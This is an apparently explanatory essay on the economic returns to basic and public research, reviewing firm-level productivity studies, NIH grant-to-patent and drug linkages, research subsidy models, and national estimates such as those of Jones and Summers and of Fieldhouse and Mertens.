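Nelson and Arrow's theory predicts a high social return to basic research, but it does not explain the high private return. A company would still do basic research until its own return fell to what it could earn elsewhere. A private premium of several hundred per cent means that companies were neglecting their own interests or that the estimate is wrong. Caution about risky projects could explain some of the premium, but only extreme caution could explain all of it.

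Griliches thought companies might still have been learning how much research to do. Organised research had spread through industry only in the 1950s and 1960s, and shifting government policies made the right amount of basic research especially hard to judge. This explanation is plausible for a premium that lasts a decade or two, but less convincing for one that lasts much longer.

He also considered that the high estimated return might come from differences in firms' opportunities. Firms with the best opportunities for research invest the most in it. Even if every firm earned the same return on its last dollar, an equation that assumes one set of coefficients for all of them could then show a high return that no firm actually earns. Adding more firms to the sample would not remove this bias.

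### Does success pay for the research?

Basic research may be a luxury that profitable firms can afford rather than a cause of their success. Griliches addressed this possibility mainly by comparing growth rates, which removes any advantage that stays constant. Consistently good management, for example, keeps a firm's productivity high but doesn't make it grow faster. The premium on basic research remained, though a run of good luck could still raise both a firm's growth and its spending on basic research.

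His results for profits, however, are what one would expect if profits pay for basic research. When he repeated the calculation with profits in place of output, he got a premium of 30 to 60, which he called "possibly too large to be credible". This pattern may not hold everywhere, because the share of basic research had no significant correlation with profitability in the French data of Akcigit and colleagues.

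In *Productivity Effects of Basic Research in Low-Tech and High-Tech Industries*, Czarnitzki and Thorwarth make the most careful attempt to deal with the problem. They followed 353 manufacturers in Flanders from 2002 to 2007. Their tests indicated that a firm's output affects how much labour, capital and research it uses later. They therefore controlled for each firm's average output in the years before the study began, so that firms that had always been large or successful would not count as evidence for basic research. They still found a premium, of about 1.6.

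Czarnitzki and Thorwarth also tested whether firms' current success was distorting the result, using each firm's earlier spending and the average spending in its industry, and found no sign of it. But success tends to persist, so a firm's spending a year or two earlier may reflect the same success. They acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect the problem.

Griliches concluded that his results were only "prima facie evidence" that basic research raises productivity, not proof. Later work has strengthened the evidence somewhat, but nobody in this line of research has observed what happens when a company increases its basic research for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

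### What "basic" may stand for

Companies classified their own research as basic in a questionnaire, and the label may stand for something else. Companies that report basic research may also have better scientists or be more willing to wait for results. Mansfield found that productivity grew faster in industries whose research was more long-term, though he did not think the interpretation was clear-cut. None of the studies can separate the effects of basic, long-term and high-quality research, because these tend to go together and firms were not asked to rate the quality of their work.

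The distinction matters for the argument that researchers should follow their curiosity. A company's basic research is usually in a field where it hopes to make money, as when Du Pont hired Carothers, and its scientists work near engineers who can use their results. If the productivity premium is real, it applies to research in a promising area chosen by a sponsor and connected to people with practical problems. The studies do not test whether the premium would be larger or smaller if scientists chose the area.

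Another difficulty is that few firms report any basic research. Only 27 per cent of the French firms did. In Griliches's sample, the typical variation between firms in the basic share was almost three times the average share, so many firms had almost none and a few had a lot. The premium is therefore largely a comparison between a minority of firms and the rest. Griliches also estimated his growth equation separately for 19 industries. The coefficient on basic research was positive in 14, so the result does not come from a single industry, but the estimate was reasonably clear in only six.

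### High-tech firms and other countries

Czarnitzki and Thorwarth's main finding was that the premium depends on the industry. In the table below, a premium of 3.3 means that a euro of basic research counts as much as 4.3 euros of other research. The first column controls for each firm's earlier output and the second does not.

| Firms | Premium, allowing for earlier output | Premium, without |
|---|---|---|
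| All | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| High-tech | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Low-tech | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low-tech firms spent about the same share of their research money on basic work as the high-tech firms, 7 per cent against 6, so the amount they did does not explain their lower premium. The estimate for them is imprecise, with a premium of 2 inside the margin of error, but the difference in premium between the two groups is statistically significant. Among high-tech firms, the premium rose with size, and small firms had none. This fits Nelson's argument that a company with many projects has more chances to use what it discovers.

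Czarnitzki and Thorwarth assumed that research affects output after one year, because their data covered too short a period to test longer delays. They pointed out that a firm's research spending changes little from year to year, so recent spending is a reasonable stand-in for earlier spending. For the same reason, their method cannot show when the benefit arrived.

The productivity premium from basic research does not appear in every country. Czarnitzki and Thorwarth report that Bronwyn Hall and Jacques Mairesse, in a 1995 study of French manufacturers, found basic research associated with productivity 5 to 9 per cent lower. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found high returns on applied research in Japan but no evidence of a relatively high return on basic research. Japanese firms developed products from outside technology faster and at lower cost than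 American firms did, so perhaps they had less need to make their own discoveries.

### Why a uniform tax credit can miss its target

Governments often subsidise company research through a tax credit that treats all of it alike. Akcigit and colleagues used their model of the French economy to assess whether this is a good way to correct underinvestment.

In their model, applied research improves one product, while a basic discovery can also have uses in other industries and makes later applied work on the same product more productive. They estimated that a basic discovery improves a product by 7.9 per cent and an ordinary applied discovery by 5 per cent. The basic discovery also raises the value of later applied work on that product for an average of about eight and a half years, and has a 12 per cent chance of an immediate use in another industry.

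These estimates rest on indirect evidence. Patent data do not record whether the research behind a patent was basic, so Akcigit and colleagues compared patents owned by public institutions with those owned by companies. Publicly owned patents received an average of 7.0 citations, and company-owned patents received 5.9. To estimate the uses of basic research in other industries, they relied on the finding that firms active in more industries do proportionally more basic research.

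Firms that are good at basic research might expand into more industries, which would undermine the inference that being in more industries leads firms to do more basic research. French nationalisations provide a way to check this. After 1981 the government nationalised many companies and often merged unrelated ones into conglomerates. Companies that the state partly owned in 1985 were still active in more industries after 2000, and this politically created breadth was also associated with more basic research.

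Companies in the model do too little basic research because they ignore its spillovers, and too much applied research because a firm that improves a competitor's product takes over the competitor's profits. The table shows how different subsidies change this. The workforce columns include public laboratories and new firms, and the last column expresses the benefit as a permanent rise in consumption.

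| Policy | Subsidy for applied research | Subsidy for basic research | Workforce in applied research | Workforce in basic research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 10% | 10% | 13.3% | 1.1% | none |
| Best uniform subsidy | 30% | 30% | 16.0% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Best separate subsidies | 11% | 49% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Ideal allocation | | | 10.2% | 6.7% | 4.6% |

In the model that Akcigit and colleagues published in 2021, a uniform subsidy raises both basic and applied research but pushes applied research further from the ideal. They warn in the abstract that such subsidies can worsen the misallocation by "oversubsidizing applied research". The share of researchers doing basic work rises from about 7 to 11 per cent, so the harm comes from the amount of applied research rather than its share. When they removed basic research from the model, the best policy was a small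 tax on research. The case for subsidising companies' research therefore depends, in this model, on the spillovers from basic research.

A higher subsidy for basic research would tempt companies to label applied projects as basic, but Akcigit and colleagues found that the policy could still work if the government lowered the applied rate to compensate. If firms mislabelled a fifth of their applied research and collected the 49 per cent basic subsidy on it, the government could cut the official applied rate to about 2 per cent, and the average subsidy on applied research would still be about 11 per cent. Lowering the rate can fully offset the mislabelling until it reaches about 23 per cent of applied research, and most of the policy's gain survives up to about 50 per cent. The government would need to know how much mislabelling there was, though. A study that Akcigit and colleagues cite found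 that when China gave tax cuts to firms that raised their research spending past a threshold, about 30 per cent of the reported increase was relabelled administrative expenses.

Akcigit and colleagues also recommended more public basic research, but their numbers support this less strongly than their abstract suggests. Adding the best level of public funding to the best uniform subsidy raises the gain only from 0.64 to 0.70 per cent. The gain reaches 2.9 per cent if companies can turn academic discoveries into products immediately, which is a hypothetical assumption, not a finding.

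### Large companies leave science

Griliches worried about a fall in companies' basic research. Measured in 1977 dollars, American industry spent $813 million on it in 1966 and $581 million in 1975, and did not exceed the 1960s level again until the early 1980s. Most of the decline relative to sales came from cuts in federal contracts. Griliches thought the loss might have been very costly, but his own results give some reason to doubt it, since research that the government paid for did less for a firm's productivity than research the firm paid for itself. (He noted that the government bought most of the output at cost, so little of the benefit would appear in the firm's accounts.)

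In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi counted the scientific papers that large companies' researchers published between 1980 and 2006, and found a fall in a range of industries. Using share prices, they also estimated that investors came to value a company's science less over the period, while the value they placed on its patents held steady.

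Arora and colleagues found that the decline in companies' published research was associated with global competition and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. Nelson's theory would predict the second association. Arora and colleagues found little support for two other explanations, that companies kept doing the research but stopped publishing it, or that science became less useful for inventions.

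Companies' retreat from basic research is hard to reconcile with a permanent premium. If basic research had kept earning them several times what other research earned, they should have expanded it and investors should have rewarded them. Either the true premium was much smaller than the estimates from the 1970s, or companies later became less able to capture it.

There is direct evidence for the second possibility. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer linked about 800,000 company papers from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when their own patents used it and less when rivals' patents did. This is the underinvestment that Nelson and Arrow predicted. Companies can also have the incentive that Cohen and Levinthal described, which is to do research in order to learn from others.

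When a rival's patent cites a company's paper, the paper may be bad for that company and good for everyone else, so a fall in the private value of company science does not mean that its value to society fell. The production-function studies can't measure that wider value, because each firm's output includes only what the firm could sell. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment*, a review published by Innovation Growth Lab in May 2026, found "little consensus" on how large the benefits of research to society are, or on how to measure its spillovers.

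## From research grants to patents and drugs

A company's accounts leave out most of what other people gain from its research. Economists can find some of those gains by linking a grant to the papers it funded, then to the patents that cite those papers, and sometimes to a drug. TRACES and the Battelle study traced a few successful innovations by hand. With databases, economists can follow hundreds of thousands of grants, including those that led to no patent or drug.

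### What a citation in a patent proves

Scientists usually thank their funders in their papers, and PubMed, the main database of medical research, has recorded these acknowledgements since 1980. Economists link papers to patents using the references in the patents. Patent law requires applicants to disclose earlier work they know of that bears on their invention, including scientific papers, according to *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists patents on approved drugs in the Orange Book.

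Patent references help an examiner judge whether an invention is new. They don't record where the idea came from, and a lawyer may have found a cited paper after the inventor finished the work. Applicants may also have reasons to cite more than they need to, as Li and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*. A citation therefore shows that a paper is relevant to an invention, but not that the inventor used it or that nobody would have made the invention without it.

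Citations also miss many of the ways research contributes to inventions. An inventor may learn something at a conference, or a company may hire a scientist who trained on a public grant. Patents also tend to cite the latest steps in a long chain of research. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) notes that the patents for the first CRISPR-based treatment for sickle cell disease do not cite Francisco Mojica's work in the early 1990s, which led to the gene-editing method.

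Despite these faults, a patent's citations to papers match what companies report in surveys better than its citations to other patents do, partly because examiners add many of the citations to patents.

### How much of science connects to patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones mapped these links across all fields in *The dual frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. They counted the fewest citations needed to connect each patent to a paper and each paper to a patent. According to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology, 61 per cent of patents were connected by citations to an earlier paper, and 80 per cent of cited papers were connected to a later patent. Most of the linked papers and patents were two to four citations from the nearest document of the other kind.

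The 80 per cent figure excludes papers that nobody cited. Long citation chains also make a connection easy to find. If ten later works cite each paper, three steps lead to 1,000 works, and a patent needs to cite only one of them. The percentages are good evidence that science and technology are connected, but we can learn little from them about how much any particular invention depended on science.

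*Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) found that patents are far more likely to cite papers that other scientists cite heavily, and that patents built directly on better-cited science are worth more. The pattern held across disciplines. If it also holds for research that has yet to be funded, funders who pick the best science will get much of the useful science without considering its uses. But they would have to judge quality without citations to the work, which accumulate only after publication. Retrosight's panel also found only a weak correlation between a project's contribution to knowledge and its health benefits, perhaps because health benefits are further removed from the laboratory than patents are.

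### Basic and applied grants compared

Li and colleagues studied almost every grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, awarded between 1980 and 2007. The sample of 365,380 grants therefore has no survivorship bias.

| | Patents acknowledge the grant | Company patents cite a paper from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any life-science patent | 8.4% of grants | 31% of grants |
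| Patent on an approved drug | under 1% | 5% |

The first column mostly counts patents that universities and hospitals took out on their own discoveries. The second column's figure for all patents is nearly four times as large, which is consistent with surveys in which managers rated publications well above patents and licences as a source of public research.

Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants. Since basic research has no agreed definition, they tried several. Of the grants whose summaries mentioned a disease, 35 per cent produced a paper that a company's patent cited, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Grants involving human subjects or patients did no better than grants that didn't. Even research on simple organisms, with no disease in view, did almost as well as research on animals closer to humans. Basic grants took longer to be linked to approved drugs but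 kept gaining links after applied grants had levelled off.

They also compared grants that scientists proposed themselves with grants that answered an NIH request for work on a particular problem. The requested grants made up 24 per cent of the total. This comes close to comparing curiosity-driven with directed research, which most other studies don't do. The two groups led to patents at similar rates, and the requested grants led to slightly more approved drugs. If choosing research for its expected use worked much worse, the requested grants should have led to fewer patents and drugs.

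The evidence is weak, however. A scientist who proposes her own project to the NIH still has to interest a health agency, and the NIH may request work on problems that are unusually hard or ready to be solved. The comparison also counts grants, not dollars, and a grant counts once whether it is cited by a single minor patent or contributed to several major drugs. Li and colleagues concluded that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research and found little evidence that it was substantially more productive.

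### A funding rule that works like a lottery

Funders and companies both invest in promising areas, so patents would follow grants even if the grants did nothing to cause them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in the NIH's rules.

At the NIH, a committee of specialists in a scientific subject, such as cell signalling, scores each grant application and ranks it against others on that subject, whatever disease they concern. One of the agency's institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then decides whether to fund it. The institute must normally fund applications in order of the rank their committees gave them until its budget runs out.

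In a simplified example from Azoulay and colleagues, the cancer institute has ten applications close to its cut-off, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. Each is for $2 million, and the two groups have the same average score and average rank. If chance decided, each group could expect to win half of the money requested for it, or $5 million. But the ranking happens to give cell signalling two grants and tumour physiology three, so cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology $1 million more.

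These "windfalls" can arise without any difference in quality, because an application's rank depends partly on what else its committee reviewed. A cancer proposal can fall below the cut-off because the same committee received a strong proposal on heart disease.

Azoulay and colleagues calculated windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, subject and year between 1980 and 2005, using the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. They adjusted for the applications' scores and ranks and counted the patents companies had obtained by 2012. An area's windfalls in the previous and following years did not predict its funding, as they would have if windfalls followed fashionable subjects. Among the funded grants near the cut-off, those with a higher rank did no better in papers or patents.

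They also tested whether public money had displaced research that companies would have done themselves. They counted all company patents that cited research similar to what the NIH had funded, whether or not the patents cited an NIH paper. If public money had only replaced private money, this total would not have changed. It rose by 2.7 patents for each extra $10 million in NIH funding, or about one patent for every two or three grants.

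The margin of error is wide, from about 0 to 5.3 patents. A less strict comparison, which used all differences in funding rather than only windfalls, gave 3.6 patents, with a range of about 2 to 5. Together, the estimates make it likely that the money produced extra patents, but the number is uncertain.

Mansfield's 28 per cent was an average return, whereas the estimate of 2.7 patents is based on grant applications that narrowly won or missed funding. It is therefore much closer to the marginal return, which a government needs when it sets a budget. The monetary value of the patents is harder to estimate. Azoulay and colleagues' rough calculation was that $10 million of grants leads to about $23 million in drug sales. That figure is not profit, because companies also have to pay for development and manufacturing.

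The sales also come late. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Azoulay estimated that research cuts begin to have effects after roughly 15 years. If the $23 million is a drug's value at launch, and launch comes 15 years after the grant, discounting at 5 per cent a year reduces it to about $11 million. But sales leave out what patients gain beyond the price they pay. Some economists put that gain at several times what the company earns. Azoulay and colleagues declined to give a rate of return because it might create false confidence.

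### Uses outside the funded disease

Azoulay and colleagues also checked whether the patents concerned the disease that the money was meant for. They assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest share of the papers it cited. An extra $10 million for research in one disease area led to 1.4 more patents in that area and 2.2 more in others, so about 60 per cent of the extra patents were in other areas. The two estimates add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so they are more useful as proportions than as totals. The share was 46 per cent in the less strict comparison, so "about half" is a fair summary of both.

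The study by Azoulay and colleagues is among the best measurements of unforeseen uses of research. Most evidence on the subject consists of stories people tell after a success, when hindsight can distort their memory of what they expected. Azoulay and colleagues instead identified each grant's intended field from the institute that funded it, which was known before the result. They could trace every grant to patents for any disease, however many years later, and near-random differences in funding helped them separate the effect of the money from the promise of the field.

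Some uses outside the funded disease are predictable. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the National Cancer Institute funding a study of how cells divide in frog embryos. A cell biologist could have predicted that this work may also matter for tissue regeneration and ageing. Three of the 17 institutes they studied cover no particular disease, so people expected other fields to use their research. The measure also misses surprising uses within the funded disease, and uses outside medicine that do not appear in these patents.

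About half of the patents concerned the disease that the NIH had paid to study. If research found uses across medical fields at random, and the 17 institutes were the same size, the share would be only about 6 per cent. The institutes differ in size, which raises that figure, but probably not close to half. A funder who wants treatments for heart disease therefore has good reason to pay for research on the heart, even though much of the benefit will go to other patients. The unforeseen uses also came from research funded by an agency that Congress funds by disease, so they are not evidence that a funder must give up its aims to get them.

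### An NIH 40 per cent smaller

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by nearly 40 per cent. Azoulay, Danielle Li, Bhaven Sampat and Matt Clancy studied how a similar past cut might have affected today's drugs. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used peer review scores from 1980 to 2007 to find the bottom 40 per cent of funded grants, which they called "at risk". They then searched for these grants in the patents of 557 small-molecule drugs (ordinary chemical medicines, often pills) that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. The table uses results reported in MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and by the Good Science Project.

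| Connection in the drug's patents | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge an NIH grant | 40 | 7.1% |
| Acknowledge an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| Cite an NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59.4% |
| Cite a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |

The 51.4 per cent counts every drug with any link to an at-risk grant, so it does not mean that half of the drugs would not exist without those grants. Biomedical patents cite 14 papers on average, according to Azoulay and colleagues' earlier study. If a drug's patents cite just four NIH papers, and each has a 40 per cent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. The actual proportion, 286 of 331, is 86 per cent. A drug that drew on NIH research is therefore likely to have some link to an at-risk grant, even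 if it relied little on at-risk research. The 11.7 per cent is a better guide to how many drugs relied heavily on at-risk research, though the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary.

The estimate assumes that a smaller NIH would have cut exactly the lowest-scoring grants and that nobody else would have paid for them. A real cut might have led the agency to give smaller grants to more people, and some of the research would have happened with other money or in other countries. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously but not literally. The estimate also leaves out vaccines and other biological drugs, medical devices, grants after 2007, research that contributed indirectly, and scientists who would have left the field. These omissions may lead it to understate the losses.

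If reviewers could tell which research would lead to drugs, the at-risk grants, which are the bottom 40 per cent, would account for far fewer than 40 per cent of the direct links. They appear behind 14 of the 40 drugs, or 35 per cent. The numbers are small, and some drugs may be linked to more than one grant, but this fits the finding that rank did not predict patents near the cut-off. Reviewers do have some foresight, as Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that across all funded grants, those with better scores went on to have better results.

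### Longer grants and more freedom

During the Second World War, the government chose research problems and managed the work. When the NIH began its grants programme after the war, its organiser, Cassius Van Slyke, promised scientists freedom from government control. His reason, quoted in Sampat's *Taking Stock*, was that the bypaths of research often lead to more important findings than the main road. But scientists came to complain that the NIH was too cautious, and an internal review in 1976 noted the view that its committees favoured "traditional, conservative, orthodox research".

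In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested whether more freedom helps scientists. They compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong records and had won prestigious early-career prizes. The institute, a private charity, funds people instead of projects. It gives them several years of support, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants were usually shorter, paid for a project described in advance and were hard to renew without results.

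The Hughes scientists went on to produce about twice as many of the most heavily cited papers as they would have if they had followed the comparison group's path. They also had more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any they had written before their appointment, and moved into new topics more often. This pattern is what one would expect if freedom encourages people to take risks.

The study is some of the most direct evidence for letting researchers follow their curiosity. But Hughes appointments also brought money and prestige, so freedom may not explain the whole difference. The charity may also have noticed promise that did not yet show in a scientist's record. It picked from an elite, and the same freedom might do less for an average researcher. The study measured success by citations from other scientists. Poege and colleagues' results suggest that heavily cited papers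 are more likely to be useful, but the Hughes study did not measure whether its scientists' work led to more drugs.

### When companies replace the government

Terence Kealey argued that private money would replace public money if governments withdrew. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues examined what happened when federal funding fell. They compared researchers in narrow fields where it suddenly and temporarily dropped by at least 40 per cent with researchers whose fields avoided such cuts. They used grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, linked to tax, patent and publication data.

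Companies did step in, but only partly. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29 per cent, while researchers' total funding still fell by 14 per cent. The research also changed:

- Publications fell by about 15 per cent, and the losses were mainly in more basic, more heavily cited work.
- The chance that a researcher founded a high-tech company fell by about 80 per cent of its average level, with the largest effect among graduate students and junior researchers.
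- The chance that a researcher was an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents attracted fewer citations and were useful in a narrower range of fields.

Babina and colleagues think the best explanation is who owns the results. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish their findings or start a company with them, while companies usually demand rights to the research they pay for. When a private firm owned a university researcher's patent, that firm had funded the research more than 40 per cent of the time. Matching patents and funders at random would have given 1.6 per cent.

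Cutting public funding increased the number of patents by university researchers but reduced the research that others could build on most easily. Patent counts can therefore rise while science gets worse, which is a reason for caution about the other studies in this section. This problem is less likely to affect Azoulay and colleagues' 2019 results because they counted company patents across a whole area of research, and the extra funding also raised the number of highly cited patents.

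Babina and colleagues' results support the theory that companies underinvest in research whose benefits they cannot keep. The results don't show that the lost research was curiosity-driven, because federal agencies such as the Defense Department also fund university research for their own purposes.

### Beyond medicine

Sampat calls biomedical research perhaps the best case for studies of this kind. Grants, papers, patents and drugs are all well documented and can be linked. Drug companies depend heavily on patents, and in Mansfield's survey they relied on academic research more than any other industry. Azoulay and colleagues add that the linear model, in which science leads to technology, is more realistic in the life sciences than elsewhere. The same funding in another field might therefore lead to fewer patents, or to uses that patents don't record.

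These methods miss some benefits of research even in medicine. Liggins's work on premature lambs led doctors to give an existing type of drug to pregnant women, so a study of newly approved drugs would not count it. Other fields may have many more such cases. In Ahmadpoor and Jones's map, mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents. This could mean that it contributes little to technology, or that it contributes through so many intermediate steps that little of its contribution can be traced through citations.

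The best evidence from outside medicine concerns military funding. *Retreating from Science*, by Gross and colleagues, studies American universities after political pressure led the Defense Department to cut its support for their research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Universities lost scientists and trained fewer PhDs, and many young researchers whom the department had funded moved to industry. Some of them patented more, like the researchers in Babina and colleagues' study, but science-based invention in the affected technologies seems to have fallen overall. In defence, science-based patents rose at first in the most exposed areas and then declined over a long period, so data from only the first few years could have made the cuts look beneficial.

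## National estimates of the return on public research

Some economists estimate the return on research from national statistics, because a country's output should reflect many uses of research that patents and drugs don't capture, including uses that nobody could trace through citations. Their estimates are among the highest in the literature. They are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same country without the research, and much else changes while the research is taking effect.

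### Thirteen dollars for each dollar

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagined that the United States stopped all research and development for one year and then resumed with exactly the same projects. The country would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But every later advance would arrive a year late. Since income per person grows by about 1.8 per cent a year in the long run, Americans would be 1.8 per cent poorer in every future year than they would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that permanent loss is worth 36 per cent of one year's GDP today. Dividing the loss by the saving gives the benefit of a dollar of research:

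(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

Each dollar therefore brings about $13 in benefits. As a yearly rate of return, this is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67 per cent.

The method avoids survivorship bias because the 2.7 per cent includes all the research that failed. It also counts only the net gain in national output when one firm's new product takes sales from another, whereas a study of company accounts would count the first firm's whole gain.

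The calculation also assumes that research produces all growth in income per person and does so immediately. Jones and Summers relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and the table shows some of the results.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Discount rate of 7 per cent | $9.5 |
| Benefits begin after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Private net investment also counts as a cost | $5.3 |
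| All investment that raises capital per person also counts | $4.0 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |

The 6.5-year lag is an average of three years for development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research, weighted by how much the country spends on each. It reduces the benefit per dollar by only about a quarter, but it cuts the rate of return from 67 to 20 per cent, because delay sharply lowers high rates of return.

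Investment matters because many ideas are useless until someone builds them into a machine. A faster chip design doesn't raise productivity until a company pays for a factory to make the chip, so some of the resulting growth is a return on the investment in the factory.

Jones and Summers conservatively estimated a return of about $5 per dollar and concluded that it is difficult to get a low return even with several corrections at once. But the return falls to about $1.40 per dollar if all investment counts as a cost, the discount rate is 7 per cent, and half of productivity growth comes from free sources, such as workers getting better at their jobs. The return could also be higher than these estimates, because GDP leaves out the value of longer lives. The calculation is good evidence that the benefits of research as a whole exceed its costs, but much weaker evidence for any particular number.

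### What the average hides

Even a perfect version of this estimate would not give the return on basic research, which accounts for about 17 per cent of American research and development. An average of $13.3 is equally consistent with basic research returning nothing and everything else $16, or with basic research returning $78 and everything else nothing. Clancy makes the same point in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* about government funding, whose return could be above or below the average.

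Jones and Summers argue that the marginal return is probably close to the average, because funders who can't predict success cannot have picked the best projects first. Evidence from NIH grants near the funding cut-off fits this argument. But Jones and Summers acknowledge that returns can also fall because today's discoveries use up the easier ideas and make later ones more expensive to find.

### Learning from changes in the federal budget

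American productivity growth has slowed since the late 1960s, and public investment in research declined over the same period. This overlap alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, because corporate research and public infrastructure had also been growing quickly before the slowdown. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for changes in research funding that were unrelated to the state of the economy.

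They went through the budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. Together these agencies account for around 90 per cent of federal research spending. They found 257 cases in which an agency's research funding rose by at least 5 per cent or fell by at least 2.5 per cent in a year, after inflation. To learn why, they read presidential speeches, congressional committee reports and newspapers.

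They excluded 46 changes made in response to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. The changes they kept included the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Nixon's "war on cancer".

They then estimated how far total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, departed from its expected path in each quarter for 15 years after a change. The expected path took account of earlier productivity, earlier research spending and share prices in industries such as technology and health, which tend to rise when investors expect innovation.

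An increase in nondefence funding had no clear effect on productivity for several years. Productivity then rose slowly, and the gain became highly significant 8 to 15 years after the increase. By the end of that period, it was about 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent added to the government's research capital, which is its accumulated research spending less depreciation. Part of the delay arose because the extra spending took about six years to peak.

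Other measures rose in a plausible order. The numbers of researchers and new technology books increased after three to eight years, followed by valuable patents and new PhDs in science and engineering. Companies also spent up to 20 cents more on their own research for each federal dollar, which is evidence against Kealey's view that public money displaces more private money than it adds.

Productivity showed no lasting rise after an increase in defence research funding, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the long-run effect is positive or negative. Secrecy could explain a smaller benefit, as could the emphasis on development, which received up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar. Defence research may also take longer than 15 years to reach the civilian economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a study of OECD countries that found gains from defence research, and universities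 that lost defence funding in the 1970s also seem to have produced fewer science-based inventions.

### From productivity to a rate of return

Some of the 0.2 per cent productivity gain came from state and local governments building more schools, roads and sewers after nondefence research funding rose, rather than directly from research. Fieldhouse and Mertens used estimates from other studies to subtract the likely effect of this building, which left a gain of about 0.11 per cent.

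The government's research capital is worth roughly 6 per cent of GDP, so adding 1 per cent to it costs about 0.06 per cent of GDP. Dividing the estimated gain of 0.11 per cent by this cost gives a return of about 185 per cent a year. A more direct method gave 171 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 107 to 222. Across the versions of the estimate that the researchers considered reliable, the return was between 140 and 210 per cent. The 2023 draft of *The Returns to Government R&D* estimated the return at 150 to 300 per cent.

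If the subtraction uses the highest published estimate of how much infrastructure raises productivity, the 0.11 falls to 0.03 and the return to about 50 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens had good reason to use lower values, which a recent survey considers more plausible, but their estimate of the return on research still depends on a figure taken from the literature on infrastructure.

The timing of the gain matters even more. Fieldhouse and Mertens count the gain from a dollar of research as soon as the dollar is spent. Subtracting depreciation of 16 per cent a year lowers their estimated return from 171 to 155 per cent. If the gain began five years later, the interest rate that balances the cost and the benefits would be only about 30 per cent, close to Mansfield's 28 per cent, which allowed for a seven-year lag. However, they found that productivity and research capital rose on similar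 schedules, which supports their assumption.

The benefit in dollars is less sensitive to the lag. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the estimated benefit is $7.43 per dollar spent, and a five-year delay would reduce this to about $5.30. The dollar figure is the more reliable of the two for comparing research with other uses of public money.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, argue that such high returns fit other evidence. One check starts from Jones and Summers's estimate that the average return on all research is 67 per cent. If public nondefence research returns 171 per cent and defence research returns nothing, private research must return about 56 per cent to produce that average. An independent study of American firms had found a return of 55 per cent.

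The match is weaker than it looks, because the 67 per cent includes growth that came from investment in capital rather than from research. Without that growth, Jones and Summers's figure is 44 per cent, which is closer to what Fieldhouse and Mertens measure. The 44 per cent figure implies that private research earns only about 15 per cent, below the 20 to 30 per cent that firm-level studies typically report. So either the estimate of the public return is too high or the 44 per cent is too low.

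### How much rests on the space race

The 257 changes provide far fewer than 257 independent pieces of evidence, because increases tend to follow one another and several agencies often gain or lose money together. When an effect takes up to 15 years to appear, 74 years of data contain only about five separate periods in which to observe it.

Most of the extra nondefence money went to NASA, and the largest changes came during the race to the moon. Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated the analysis without NASA and got almost the same return, 160 per cent, but the range widened to between 62 and 401 per cent. When they also allowed defence research to have its own effect, the figures without NASA became too imprecise to use. Dropping five-year blocks of data made little difference, except that the result became only marginally significant without the late 1950s and early 1960s.

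The estimate therefore relies heavily on one episode, during which the United States was also building its interstate highways. The economist John Fernald has argued that the highways gave productivity a large one-time boost. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that a given increase in infrastructure always has the same effect. They acknowledge that if Fernald is right, they have probably credited research with too much of the growth in those years.

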